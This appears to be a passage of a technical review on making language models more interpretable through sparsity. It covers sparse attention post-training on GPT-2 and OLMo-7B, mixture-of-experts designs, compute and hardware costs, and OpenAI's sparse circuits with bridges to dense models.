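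The contrast with dense models may be smaller than these scores suggest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that a dense model's circuits can be described with as few ordinary neurons as sparse autoencoder features. A circuit with few neurons is easier to study, but its neurons can still respond to unrelated things in other contexts.

### Removing links between tokens

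Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a finished model. They retrain it to draw on as few earlier tokens as possible while keeping its loss below a limit:

minimise the number of attention links, subject to L ≤ τ

where τ is the highest loss they allow. This is close to a direct search of the Rashomon set, since it looks for the simplest model that meets a loss limit. The search covers only models that training can reach from the original one.

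Draye and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They set each model's loss limit slightly above its original loss, and both models finished within 0.01 nats of their limits.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss (nats per token) | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss limit | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention links still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

OLMo-7B largely kept its benchmark results, but its loss rose by about 0.04 nats, four times the tolerance of 0.01. If the Chinchilla fit applied to its training text, that gap would correspond to about 57% more training compute. The sparse model's loss is therefore close to the original's, but not near-optimal by a strict standard.

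The circuit for copying a sequence of letters needed 9 attention heads in the sparse GPT-2, compared with 61 in the original. Across the tasks tested, the sparse circuits had between 5.4 and 97 times fewer attention links. In a small model trained to add two-digit numbers, each step of the sparse version attends to the digits it has to add, and to the carried digit only when there is one.

This shows that much of the attention in an ordinary language model is redundant. No other experiment of this kind has succeeded at this scale with so little loss in performance. But the rest of the network is still dense, so a reader can see which earlier words an attention head draws on, but often not what later layers do with them. Draye and colleagues warn against treating the sparse circuits as complete explanations.

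### Mixtures of many experts

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in another way, because they use only a few of their experts on each token. Developers use them because they perform well for the amount of computation they need, so any gain in readability doesn't require giving up performance.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that the experts in mixture-of-experts models respond to fewer unrelated things than the corresponding layers of dense models, and that many specialise in narrow linguistic or semantic tasks. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports a similar pattern in toy models. These kept concepts more separate than dense models did, at about the same loss, but they handled artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues also cite work in which the active units of mixture-of-experts models still mix concepts.

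An expert can itself be a dense network with millions of weights, so knowing what it is for doesn't explain how it works. Some designs therefore use much smaller experts. In their survey, Gao, Meng and colleagues describe Monet, which builds hundreds of thousands of tiny experts from a compact set of weights so that each can specialise in a single feature. With so many experts, the router is harder to train and may leave some almost unused. Gao, Meng and colleagues say that most interpretable designs, including Monet, have been tested only at small or moderate scale.

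The survey also covers *Backpack* models, which give each word several fixed vectors for its different meanings. The prediction is a weighted sum of these vectors, so a person can inspect or edit one meaning at a time. But a transformer computes the weights from the whole context, which leaves much of the difficult part unexplained.

### Existence, training methods and cost

These experiments show that models with more readable parts can reach the same losses as ordinary small models, but not whether an equally readable model exists at the loss of the best current systems. Such a model might exist, since Gao and colleagues say their training leaves many neurons unused and probably doesn't explore the possible arrangements of connections efficiently.

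Finding a good sparse model with known methods already takes a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. On the Chinchilla fit, a hundredfold increase in training compute roughly halves the part of the loss above the irreducible level. Suppose a dense model is 0.25 nats above that level and the same ratio applies to it. A sparse model trained with the same compute would then have a loss 0.26 to 0.47 nats higher than the dense model's, which is at least 26 times the tolerance of 0.01.

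Sparse networks are inefficient partly because of hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on other work. Gao and colleagues think better software would help, but that sparse networks of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

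Sparsity can save computation when interpretability isn't the goal. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse models matched the accuracy of dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer training operations when text was limited and the researchers could choose the best level of sparsity. People may not be able to read the circuits at that level, and fewer operations don't always make training faster on actual hardware.

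The designs have reached very different sizes:

| Design | Largest models | Cost | What becomes easier to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few nonzero weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute for similar ability | Circuits for simple tasks |
| Few active neurons | About 22 million weights, without the vocabulary | 8 times as many neurons for the same loss | Individual neurons |
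| Few attention links | 7 billion weights | 0.04 nats | Which earlier tokens matter |
| Many experts | Commercial systems | None, compared with dense models | Roughly what each expert does |

The first row gives the scale beyond which Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable. The proof-step networks are somewhat larger, since one with 75% of its weights at zero still has about 104 million nonzero weights, but they learned only one kind of task. The ICML conference version of the OpenAI paper repeats the limit, as does *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

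Companies mostly don't publish the sizes of their strongest models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, thousands of times the number of nonzero weights in the readable sparse models. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of interpretable models up to GPT-3's level of ability, which is far below that of current systems. They consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model with their method.

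### From simple tasks to general behaviour

Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they explained because they looked simple. All 20 tasks concern small choices in Python, and none requires a model to recall a birth date or follow a long argument. When Leo Gao announced the paper on the Alignment Forum (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. Those presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

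Gao and colleagues largely concede the point. They expect complex behaviour in more capable models to produce "extremely large and complicated circuits" even if all goes well, and think people might need other AI systems to make sense of them. They also accept that some abilities may have no simple description. According to OpenAI's summary, large parts of the existing sparse models remain uninterpreted.

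They suggest that sparse and dense models may use the same basic mechanisms at many sizes. If so, researchers could learn the mechanisms from small readable models and then look for them in large ones. The bracket mistake that appeared in both kinds of model supports the idea of shared mechanisms. Sparse and dense models also have trouble with mostly the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. But the same tokens can be hard for two models for different reasons, and a shared way of counting brackets is little evidence of how larger models reason.

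Gao and colleagues also propose explaining only part of the model. They trained sparse networks alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate between the activations of the two. They found the channel in a sparse network that records the type of quotation mark, changed its value, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model was then much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

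With this method, a company could keep its dense model and explain part of it by training a sparse companion model only on behaviour that matters for safety, such as deception or refusing a request. In a post on the different kinds of sparsity, Leo Gao says he accepts the drawback of having to train a new interpretable model in return for clean circuits. He therefore uses readable models mainly to study other networks, whereas Rudin wants people to use the readable model itself.
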